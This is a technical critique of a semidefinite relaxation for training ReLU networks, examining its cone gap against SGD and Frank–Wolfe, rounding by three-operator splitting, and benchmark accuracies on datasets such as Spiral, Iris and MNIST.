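The width argument does not apply to these datasets. The critical width is at most nc + 1, which is 126 for Random and 181 for Spiral, so the width gap at 300 neurons is zero, as the section on width showed. This bound contradicts the claim, repeated in the paper's appendix, that the critical width in these examples can exceed 300.

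The SGD losses fit this. They agree to two decimals at 100, 200 and 300 neurons in all four settings, and Prakhya and colleagues report no significant improvement beyond 300. Even narrow networks do well on Spiral. At γ = 0.01, the best 10-neuron run ended 0.3 per cent above the 300-neuron loss, and the best 5-neuron run ended 2.6 per cent above it. Five neurons are far too few on Random, where the loss at γ = 0.01 is more than twelve times the 300-neuron loss.

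### Did SGD stop too high?

Without a width gap, the difference between SGD and the relaxation is the cone gap plus the optimisation gap. On Spiral at γ = 0.1 this difference is 0.358, so SGD ended at most 2.2 per cent above the best possible network, however the difference divides between the two gaps. On Spiral at γ = 0.01 it is 3.501, and we need an independent estimate of F_CP to tell how much comes from each gap.

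In their appendix, Prakhya and colleagues reran SDP-NN alongside two methods from Sahiner and colleagues, using the latter's public code. One is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which builds a network one neuron at a time. The other is the relaxation that treats each activation pattern separately, but the code supports this method only for classification.

| Method | Random, γ = 0.1 | Random, γ = 0.01 | Spiral, γ = 0.1 | Spiral, γ = 0.01 | Type of bound on F_CP |
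|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 300 neurons | 8.090 | 0.936 | 16.593 | 15.159 | upper |
| Frank–Wolfe | 8.213 | 1.099 | 16.593 | 15.184 | upper |
| Relaxation per pattern | – | – | 16.660 | 15.853 | lower, if solved accurately |
| SDP-NN | 7.275 | 0.755 | 16.235 | 11.658 | lower |

On Spiral at γ = 0.01, the final losses of Frank–Wolfe and SGD differ by 0.025, while that of SDP-NN is 3.5 lower. Frank–Wolfe works on a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum as SGD can. Since two such different methods stop at almost the same loss, both are most likely close to the optimum, in which case most of the 3.5 is the cone gap. Even if both had stopped a full unit too high, which is 40 times the difference between them, the cone gap would still be 2.5, or 71 per cent of the total.

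This evidence has several weak points. Frank–Wolfe needs a budget t for the total size of the neurons, and Prakhya and colleagues took t from the SGD solution instead of searching for the best value. This seems circular, but it would do no harm if Frank–Wolfe had converged:

1. The lowest squared error of any network with total size t is a convex function of t.
2. When SGD has converged, scaling all the output weights slightly up or down does not change the loss to first order. Along this scaling, the squared error therefore falls by γ for each unit of added size.
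3. If no network of the same size has a lower squared error, the convex function touches the SGD solution and has slope −γ there. The squared error plus γt is then at its minimum.

So if Frank–Wolfe converged to SGD's squared error at SGD's own budget, that would prove the SGD solution optimal. On Spiral at γ = 0.1 the two losses agree to three decimals, but the appendix does not show that Frank–Wolfe had converged. The other Frank–Wolfe runs ended with higher losses than SGD, which alone does not show whether the SGD solutions are optimal. The appendix also gives no Frank–Wolfe lower bound, although the algorithm could supply one with almost no extra computation, as the previous section noted.

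Frank–Wolfe clearly did not converge on Random. At γ = 0.01 its final loss was 0.163, or 17 per cent, above SGD's. That excess is almost as large as the 0.181 difference between SGD and SDP-NN, so the run can't show how much of that difference is due to a cone gap. Better evidence is that SGD reached the same average loss at three widths. Sahiner and colleagues also found, on one dataset made in the same way and at γ = 0.02, that SGD with 50 neurons nearly matched a much longer Frank–Wolfe run. A cone gap is the likely explanation here too, but the evidence is weaker than for Spiral.

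The relaxation per pattern should have settled the matter for Spiral. It is exact for two features, so its minimum is F_CP. The reported values, 16.660 and 15.853, are instead above the SGD losses, which is impossible for a correct lower bound. Prakhya and colleagues explain that the methods list sign patterns for a network of 300 neurons and so approximate the 300-neuron solution. But the patterns depend only on the data, and neither program contains the number of neurons. There are at least three other possible causes:

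- The solver may have stopped early. It took about five seconds, against more than 1,000 for SDP-NN.
- The two papers scale the objective differently. Sahiner and colleagues halve the squared error but not the weight decay, so their β corresponds to γ = 2β. A run that uses the same number for both solves a different problem.
- The code may have missed some patterns. If "300 hidden neurons" means that it drew 300 random vectors to find the patterns, it probably missed some of the narrowest of the roughly 114 sectors on Spiral. Leaving out patterns can only raise the optimal value.

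Missing patterns would also affect the Frank–Wolfe values, but not SGD, which can use any pattern. In Sahiner and colleagues' own spiral test, however, the relaxation agreed with SGD. This agreement with a working lower bound supports the view that SGD reaches the optimum on Spiral.

The lower bound from a trained network's residual, described in the previous section, would be a direct check that takes little compute and doesn't depend on any of the programs in the table.

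### Why a network without bias terms fits the spiral badly

The best Spiral networks have a loss of about 15, which is high for 60 points and as many as 300 neurons, because they have no bias terms. SDP-NN for Spiral has 125 rows, which is 2 × 60 + 2 + 3, so the inputs did not include a column of ones.

A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t > 0, so the class with the largest output is the same along any ray from the origin. The arms of a spiral wind around the origin, so a ray can cross several classes at different distances. The network can separate such points only if their directions differ at least slightly.

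Separating nearby directions requires large weights. For example, one point might lie at distance 0.2 with target 1, and another at distance 0.8 with target 0, in a direction 2 degrees away. The smallest network that fits both is one neuron whose boundary passes through the far point. Its output on the near point is 0.2 × sin 2°, or about 0.007, per unit of size, so it needs a size of about 143 to reach the target of 1. At γ = 0.01 its weight decay penalty is 1.43, which is more than the squared error of 1 for outputting zero on both points. At γ = 0.1 the penalty would be 14.3.

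Points at the origin are even worse, because the network always outputs zero there. Sahiner and colleagues counted 114 activation patterns on their spiral, which is 2 × 57. We would get that number if one point of each class were at the origin and the other 57 were on different lines through it. Each of the three points at the origin would add 1 to the loss of every network.

The relaxation has the same limitations. As the proof for one feature showed, its activation vectors for points on the same ray are proportional, and at the origin they are zero. It also has no cone gap with only two training points, so it can't reach a lower objective than a network on the pair in the example. Its advantage on the spiral must come from handling many directions at once.

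### How the relaxation separates many directions

A regular version of the problem shows how large this advantage can be. It has q evenly spaced lines through the origin, where q is even, with an angle δ = 180°/q between neighbours. Each line contains two training points, one on each side of the origin at distance 1. Both points on a line have the same target, and the targets alternate between 1 and −1 from one line to the next.

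Let S be the sum of output times target over all 2q points, so that a perfect fit has S = 2q. For a neuron with unit input weights u and output weight v, the outputs at the two points on line j add up to v|x_j·u|. Neighbouring lines have opposite targets, so these terms almost cancel in S, except near the neuron's boundary, where |x_j·u| has a kink. Summing the series shows that a neuron of size 1 contributes at most tan(δ/2) to S. A network therefore needs a total size of at least S / tan(δ/2).

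For the relaxation, take the vectors h_j from the three-point problem. They lie in a plane, have squared length ½, and have a price tr U of 1. For one of the points on line j, set

a_j = ½(h_j + c_j) and b_j = ½(c_j − h_j),

and swap the two vectors for the point on the other side. The vectors c_j are perpendicular to the plane and also have squared length ½, which makes a_j and b_j perpendicular. In the three-point problem all the c_j were equal. Here each line has a small component of its own:

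c_j = (√(cos δ) e + √(1 − cos δ) e_j)/√2,

where e and all the e_j are perpendicular unit vectors. The inner product of vectors from two different lines is ⅛(cos δ ± cos θ), where θ is the angle between the lines. No two lines are closer than δ, so this is never negative, and all the constraints of SDP-NN hold.

When we add the c_j with alternating signs, the common part e cancels and the separate parts e_j remain, so the sum has length √q sin(δ/2). The relaxation can therefore reach a given S with a weight decay √q cos(δ/2) times smaller than a network's. That factor is 1 for two lines, where we know there is no cone gap. It is 1.85 for four lines and 5.47 for thirty.

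The difference arises because a neuron has only one boundary. It can separate neighbouring lines at only one place, so separating them everywhere takes one neuron per line. In the relaxation, a single unit of size is enough to give every line its own small component.

Like Spiral, the problem with 30 lines has 60 points, two features and a loss of 60 for the zero network. Both optimisation problems then reduce to minimising (60 − S)²/60 plus the weight decay needed for S.

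| γ | Best network, any width | Relaxation, at most | F_SDP / F_CP, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.90 | 2.07 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 59.87 | 19.11 | 32% |

These ratios involve no gradient descent, so the cone gap alone can be far larger than the difference of 3.5 on Spiral. As γ goes to zero, the ratio tends to 1/(√q cos(δ/2)), which goes to zero as the number of lines grows, so no constant positive lower bound on the ratio holds for all datasets, even with two features and one output. The targets were chosen to be as hard as possible for a network. The spiral has three classes and points at different distances, so its gap should be smaller, but its neighbouring lines can also belong to different classes.

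This also suggests why the gap on Spiral nearly disappears at γ = 0.1. The relaxed solution that is optimal at γ = 0.01 is still allowed at γ = 0.1, where its objective rises from 11.658 to at least 16.235. Its weight decay must therefore be at least (16.235 − 11.658)/0.09 = 50.9 times γ. At γ = 0.1 this is more than 5, which outweighs the better fit. Prakhya and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gap to a smoother landscape, but the SGD losses level off in the same way at both values of γ, so there is no sign that training was harder at γ = 0.01.

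### The ratio depends on the baseline

The approximation ratio compares both losses with zero, which no network reaches when γ is positive. Another baseline is the loss of the zero network, ‖Y‖², which is 60 for Spiral because each of the 60 target rows contains a single 1. With this baseline, we can measure what fraction of the relaxation's reduction in loss SGD also achieves.

| Spiral | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
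|---|---|---|
| Reduction from 60 by SDP-NN | 43.765 | 48.342 |
| Reduction from 60 by SGD | 43.407 | 44.841 |
| Difference | 0.358 | 3.501 |
| Difference as a share of SDP-NN's reduction | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Published ratio F_SDP / F_SGD | 97.84% | 76.90% |

So the same difference at γ = 0.01 is 23 per cent of the SGD loss but only 7.2 per cent of the possible reduction. Both losses include a large error that neither method can remove, and part of it doesn't depend on the method. If three points are at the origin, they add 3 to both losses. Removing them would lower the published ratio from 76.9 to 71.2 per cent without changing the relaxation or the training.

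The zero-network baseline can also mislead. On Random, the targets come from 100 neurons with standard normal weights, so ‖Y‖² averages 25 × 5 × 100 = 12,500. The differences of 0.815 and 0.181 are both less than 0.01 per cent of this, so the relaxation looks perfect, but so would any method that fits the data reasonably well. In the problem with 30 lines and γ = 0.1, the same baseline makes the relaxation look very loose, because the best network reduces the loss by only 0.13 and the relaxation reduces it by at least 40.9.

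For Random, the published ratio is more informative. If we treat the SGD losses as optimal, the best network at γ = 0.01 has a loss of 0.936 there and would have a loss of at least 8.090 at γ = 0.1. Its total size is therefore at least (8.090 − 0.936)/0.09 = 79.5, and weight decay makes up at least 85 per cent of its loss at γ = 0.01. The ratio of 80.66 per cent thus mostly compares how much weight the network and the relaxation need to fit the same targets.

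We can also express this gap as a change in γ. F_CP is concave in γ, and it is zero at γ = 0 because a network can fit the Random targets exactly. The relaxation's value at γ = 0.01 is therefore no higher than the value a network would reach with γ reduced by 19 per cent. At γ = 0.1 the corresponding reduction is at least 10 per cent, and in the three-point problem it was 5.7 per cent.

The absolute difference and the ratio to the SGD loss are the relevant numbers for judging how much a trained network could improve. On Spiral at γ = 0.01, SDP-NN guarantees only that the SGD loss is at most 3.5 above the optimum, but the comparison with Frank–Wolfe suggests that the true gap is close to zero.

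### More features, more points, other values of γ

Both datasets have only two input features, so there are at most 2n activation patterns and exact methods are available. It also means that 57 distinct lines through the origin are on average only about 3 degrees apart. Inputs with more features have more room to spread out, which could make neighbouring points easier for a network to separate and reduce the cone gap. But perpendicular inputs can also have a gap, as the five-by-five example in the section on SDP-NN showed. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is stronger at 8 or 34 features, the sizes of two of the real datasets.

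The number of points, n, also varies little. Random has 25 points and Spiral has 60. The two datasets also differ in their targets and number of outputs, so we can't separate the effect of n. In the problem with alternating lines, the ratio gets worse as points are added.

Two values of γ are not enough to locate the worst case. The ratio tends to 1 when γ is large, because both programs then return zero weights. On Spiral it should also tend to 1 as γ goes to zero, if the 57 points away from the origin are on different lines, because a network with large enough weights can then fit all of them and both losses approach 3. The lowest ratio would then occur at an intermediate γ, and there is no reason to expect it at γ = 0.01. On Random, an exact fit is possible, so the ratio instead approaches a fixed value below 1 as γ goes to zero. This value is the ratio of the smallest total sizes that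 fit the data in the two programs, and the result at γ = 0.01 is probably already close to it.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The follow-up by Prakhya and Yurtsever has no numerical tests, and it leaves the relaxation of regularised problems to future work.

The closest comparison is in network verification, where Zhang and colleagues had exact values and could therefore distinguish a weak relaxation from a solver that had stopped early. On one small test network, their low-rank solver found the exact optimum in 95 per cent of queries, and their certificate never accepted a solution that was not globally optimal. The same design would work for training on planar data. The value of the per-pattern relaxation, solved accurately with all 114 patterns, would replace the SGD loss in the denominator and give F_SDP / F_CP directly.

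## Do the benchmark accuracies show that the relaxation is tight?

The benchmark accuracies are weak evidence either way. Prakhya and colleagues write in their abstract that they evaluate the tightness of the relaxation, "demonstrating its competitive performance in test accuracy". They measured these accuracies on five real datasets and published no approximation ratio for any of them. They also had to convert SDP-NN's matrix into network weights before they could classify anything, so each accuracy depends on that conversion as well as on the relaxation.

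### From a matrix back to a network

Rounding means turning the solution of a relaxed problem into a solution of the original one. If SDP-NN has a cone gap, no network produces the optimal matrix Λ★, so rounding has to use a nearby matrix that a network can produce. Even when a convex program is exact, recovering a network from its solution can be hard, as Prakhya and Yurtsever point out for linear networks.

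Prakhya and colleagues formulate rounding as a search for the closest network:

minimise ‖Λ★ − LLᵀ‖² over matrices L with p rows and R columns, where every column is a ReLU neuron.

A column holds the four parts (α, β, u, v) of one neuron, and the u and v parts of the solution are the network's weights. They set R = 300 to keep the computation manageable. The problem is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic that splits the conditions on a neuron into two sets:

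- D₁ contains the matrices L in which α and β are never negative and never both positive at the same training point.
- D₂ contains the matrices L in which every column satisfies Xu = α − β.

A matrix in both sets corresponds to a network. Finding the nearest such matrix would require choosing the best activation pattern for every column, but the nearest matrix in either set alone is easy to compute. For D₁, we replace negative activations with zero, and where α and β are both positive at a training point, we set the smaller one to zero. For D₂, we multiply L by I − M⁺M, where M is the matrix from the trace equation and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. This removes exactly the part of each column that violates Xu = α − β.

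Suppose the only training point is x = 1 and a column has α = 2, β = 0.5 and u = 1.5. The column satisfies u = α − β but has two positive activations. Projecting it onto D₁ gives (2, 0, 1.5), which no longer satisfies u = α − β. Projecting that onto D₂ gives about (1.83, 0.17, 1.67), which satisfies the equation but again has two positive activations, though β has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. Repeating the two steps converges to (1.75, 0, 1.75), which is a neuron.

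The heuristic, three-operator splitting, combines the two projections with a gradient step on the distance to Λ★. It keeps a running matrix S and repeats three steps:

1. Project S onto D₁ to get L.
2. Take 2L − S, subtract η times the gradient 4(LLᵀ − Λ★)L, and project the result onto D₂ to get L′.
3. Replace S with S − L + L′.

If L and L′ become equal, the result is in both sets and therefore a network. Prakhya and colleagues start from a square root of Λ★, cut or extended to 300 columns, and run 1,000 iterations with η equal to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Λ★. Because SDP-NN enforces the trace equation, every column of that square root already satisfies Xu = α − β, so the starting point violates only the conditions of D₁. If the added columns are zero, they stay zero, since the gradient and both projections leave them unchanged. On Iris, where Λ★ has 157 rows, the rounded network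 would then have at most 157 active neurons.

This procedure is not guaranteed to converge. *A Three-Operator Splitting Scheme and its Optimization Applications* (2015) introduced the method and proved convergence for monotone operators, which in optimisation correspond to convex problems. *A three-operator splitting algorithm for nonconvex sparsity regularization* (2020) extends the proof to a class of non-convex problems, provided a certain energy function is not too flat near its critical points. Prakhya and colleagues know of no result that covers a non-convex constraint set such as D₁.

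The closest matrix also may not have the lowest training loss. For the MNIST problem, 97 per cent of the entries of Λ★ are products of activations, and only 0.5 per cent are network outputs. The distance weights all entries equally, so the search may match the outputs less accurately in order to match activation products that don't appear in the loss.

### The accuracies on five datasets

Prakhya and colleagues split each real dataset in half for training and testing. They compared the rounded networks with 300-neuron networks trained by SGD and two kernel methods. Kernel methods predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) describes an infinitely wide network whose hidden layer stays random. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent, under certain assumptions. The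 table shows test accuracy in per cent. The number of test points is calculated from the split and is consistent with the published accuracies.

| Dataset (test points) | γ | SGD | NNGP | NTK | SDP-NN | SDP-NN with bias | SDP-NN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (75) | 0.1 | 96.0 | 82.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 39 |
| | 0.01 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 100 | 171 |
| Ionosphere (175) | 0.1 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 4,416 |
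| | 0.01 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 8,150 |
| Pima Indians (384) | 0.1 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 | 12,256 |
| | 0.01 | 55.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 13,564 |
| Bank Notes (686) | 0.1 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 86.0 | 99.1 | 102,919 |
| | 0.01 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 98.0 | 101,952 |
| MNIST (1,000) | 0.1 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 66,157 |
| | 0.01 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 155,810 |

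Without bias terms, SDP-NN beats SGD in five of the ten settings, ties in one and loses in four. It is ahead on Ionosphere and Pima at both values of γ. On Bank Notes at γ = 0.01, it misclassifies 160 notes, while SGD misclassifies 10. On MNIST, it is about two percentage points behind SGD and seven to ten behind the better kernel method.

Adding a bias term to the first layer largely corrects the poor accuracy on Bank Notes and improves accuracy on Pima. Across all settings, accuracy rose in six and fell in four, including both MNIST settings, although Prakhya and colleagues describe the effect as a general increase.

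The longest SDP run took 155,810 seconds, or about 43 hours, on MNIST at γ = 0.01. Bank Notes took longer than MNIST at γ = 0.1, although its program has fewer than half as many variables, so running time depends on more than program size. The comparison includes no running times for the other methods.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. One error on Iris changes accuracy by 1.3 points, so SDP-NN's lead over SGD at γ = 0.1 amounts to two flowers. On Ionosphere the lead is five test examples at each γ. Even if the SDP network were right on all the examples where the two classifiers disagree, a five-to-nil result would occur by chance one time in 16. The table gives one accuracy per setting and no measure of spread across splits. The kernel results also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint by Prakhya and colleagues, NTK scored 90.3 per cent on Ionosphere at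 γ = 0.1, which halves SDP-NN's lead over it.

### What the accuracies count

For classification, Prakhya and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. Choosing the threshold on test data inflates the accuracies by an unknown amount, which may be larger for some methods than others.

The published figures also suggest an unusual definition of accuracy. On Bank Notes at γ = 0.01, SDP-NN has an accuracy of 0.767 but a weighted F1 score, which combines each class's precision and recall, of 0.893. If each note received exactly one predicted class, the F1 score could exceed the accuracy by at most a few points, because the two classes are of similar size.

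A likely explanation is that the threshold applies to each output separately, and a test point counts as correct only if the right output is the only one that passes. Suppose the outputs for a genuine note are 0.7 for "genuine" and 0.6 for "forged". The larger output is the right one, but both pass a threshold of 0.5, so the note counts as an error. If so, the accuracy depends partly on the scale of the outputs.

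The Pima results support the same conclusion. Of the 768 patients in the dataset, 500 do not have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" is right for 65 per cent of them. If each patient had a single score between 0 and 1, a high enough threshold would produce that prediction, so the best threshold could hardly do worse. SGD scored 58.3 and 55.7 per cent, and both kernel methods and SDP-NN without bias also scored below 65. Only SDP-NN with bias did better than the constant prediction, assuming that the test half has roughly the same share of diabetics as the whole dataset. Beating SGD on Pima is therefore weak evidence that the relaxation is tight.

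SGD may also have stopped early on Pima. Prakhya and colleagues ran it for five million iterations at γ = 0.1, with an initial step size of 10⁻⁸. The step size times the number of iterations is 0.05, compared with 5 on Random and 8 on Spiral. In plain gradient descent, weight decay alone multiplies a weight by e to the power −γ times this product, which on Pima shrinks it by about 0.5 per cent over the whole run. Unless the code used momentum or started from very small weights, weight decay had almost no effect, and the final network is unlikely to minimise the objective that SDP-NN relaxes.

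### Accuracy and tightness can come apart

A relaxation can be tight and still lead to a useless classifier. When γ is large enough, F_SDP and F_CP both equal ‖Y‖², and the optimal network has all its weights at zero. Rounding recovers this network exactly, but the network gives the same output for every input.

Conversely, the three-point problem from the section on SDP-NN has a cone gap, with F_SDP = 0.2762 and F_CP = 0.2925 at γ = 0.1. All three targets are 1, so we count an output above zero as a correct classification. The table shows three networks that a rounding step might return, each with three neurons that point at different training points.

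| Output on each point | Points classified correctly | Training loss | F_SDP / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.2925 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 1.98 | 14% |

All three classify perfectly, including the one with a loss almost seven times the optimum. Classification here depends only on the sign of the output, while the loss also depends on how close the outputs are to 1 and how large the weights are.

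Accuracy on new inputs is even less directly related to tightness. Two networks with the same lifted matrix can make different predictions away from the training data, as networks A and B did. The relaxation determines at most the matrix, so the choice between such networks depends on the rounding.

The benchmark results show the same pattern. The two kernel methods have the highest accuracies on MNIST, although neither minimises the weight-decay objective and NNGP never trains a hidden layer. Adding a bias cannot raise F_CP or F_SDP, because setting the bias to zero recovers the old problem, but accuracy fell in four settings. SDP-NN without bias is at least as accurate at γ = 0.1 as at 0.01 on every dataset, but this need not come from a tighter relaxation under stronger weight decay, since SGD, which involves no relaxation, also does better at γ = 0.1 on four of the five datasets.

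A poor accuracy is equally hard to interpret. The 76.7 per cent on Bank Notes could come from a loose relaxation, an inaccurate SDP solution, a rounding run that had not converged, or outputs on the wrong scale for the threshold. If the SGD network also had no bias terms, its 98.5 per cent shows that this architecture can reach high accuracy, but not which of the four causes is responsible.

In the conference version, Prakhya and colleagues argue that being able to extract a working network confirms that the SDP solution encodes the necessary information. The Iris result, one error in 75, supports this to the extent that Λ★ contains enough information to build a good classifier, but it doesn't bound F_SDP / F*_m. They also state that rounding is not part of their theoretical contribution and leave better rounding methods to future work.

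### The rounded network's training loss

The number that bears on tightness is the training loss of the rounded network, which Prakhya and colleagues do not report. To compute it, we take the weights u_j and v_j from the rounding, calculate max(0, Xu_j) afresh, and add up the squared error and the weight decay. This works even if the rounding has not converged, since any weights define a valid network. With F_round for the result,

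F_SDP ≤ F_CP ≤ F*₃₀₀ ≤ F_round.

If F_round is close to F_SDP, the relaxation is tight and the rounded network is nearly optimal, which we can conclude without any argument about local minima in SGD. If F_round is much higher, the relaxation may be loose or the rounding may be poor. The SGD loss then gives a second upper bound on the optimal loss, and we can compare the lower of the two bounds with F_SDP.

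A small correction after rounding would make the test fairer. We keep only the direction of each neuron's input weights and rescale the neuron so that its two weight vectors have equal length. The weight decay is then γ times the sum of the neuron sizes, and choosing the best sizes and output directions is a convex problem that a standard solver can handle. In the three-point example, this moves the outputs from 0.2 to 0.95 and lowers the loss from 1.98 to the optimum of 0.2925. The remaining difference of 0.0163 from F_SDP is exactly the cone gap. In general, the correction removes errors in the output weights and neuron sizes but cannot add a missing activation pattern.

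*Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) offers a precedent from training with discrete weights. Its method also solves a conic relaxation and rounds the solution, using a greedy repair step followed by iterative refinement. The method accepts the rounded weights only if they satisfy every constraint, with an error of at most 10⁻⁸ in the linear ones, and the paper compares the resulting network with the relaxation's bound.

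Rounding has a proven guarantee for some problems, such as Max-Cut. Goemans and Williamson's method cuts the vectors of the SDP solution with a random plane, and *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) cites the result that this method returns on average at least 87.856 per cent of the true optimum. SDP-NN cannot have a guarantee of this kind relative to its own bound. If a rounding method always returned a network with a loss of at most C times F_SDP, for a fixed C, then F_CP would never exceed C times F_SDP. But in the problem with alternating lines in the plane, the ratio of F_SDP to F_CP goes to zero as the number of lines grows and γ shrinks.

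The gap on a particular dataset can be measured without a guarantee, however. Iris is the easiest dataset to start with because SDP-NN took at most 171 seconds on it and 300 neurons are enough to rule out a width gap. The programs for the larger datasets are probably too big for the interior-point solver, and a first-order solver such as SCS returns a dual point that may slightly violate the constraints. Its value is a valid lower bound on the training loss only after a correction for that violation. Evaluating the rounded network takes one pass over the training data, which is negligible next to a 43-hour SDP run.
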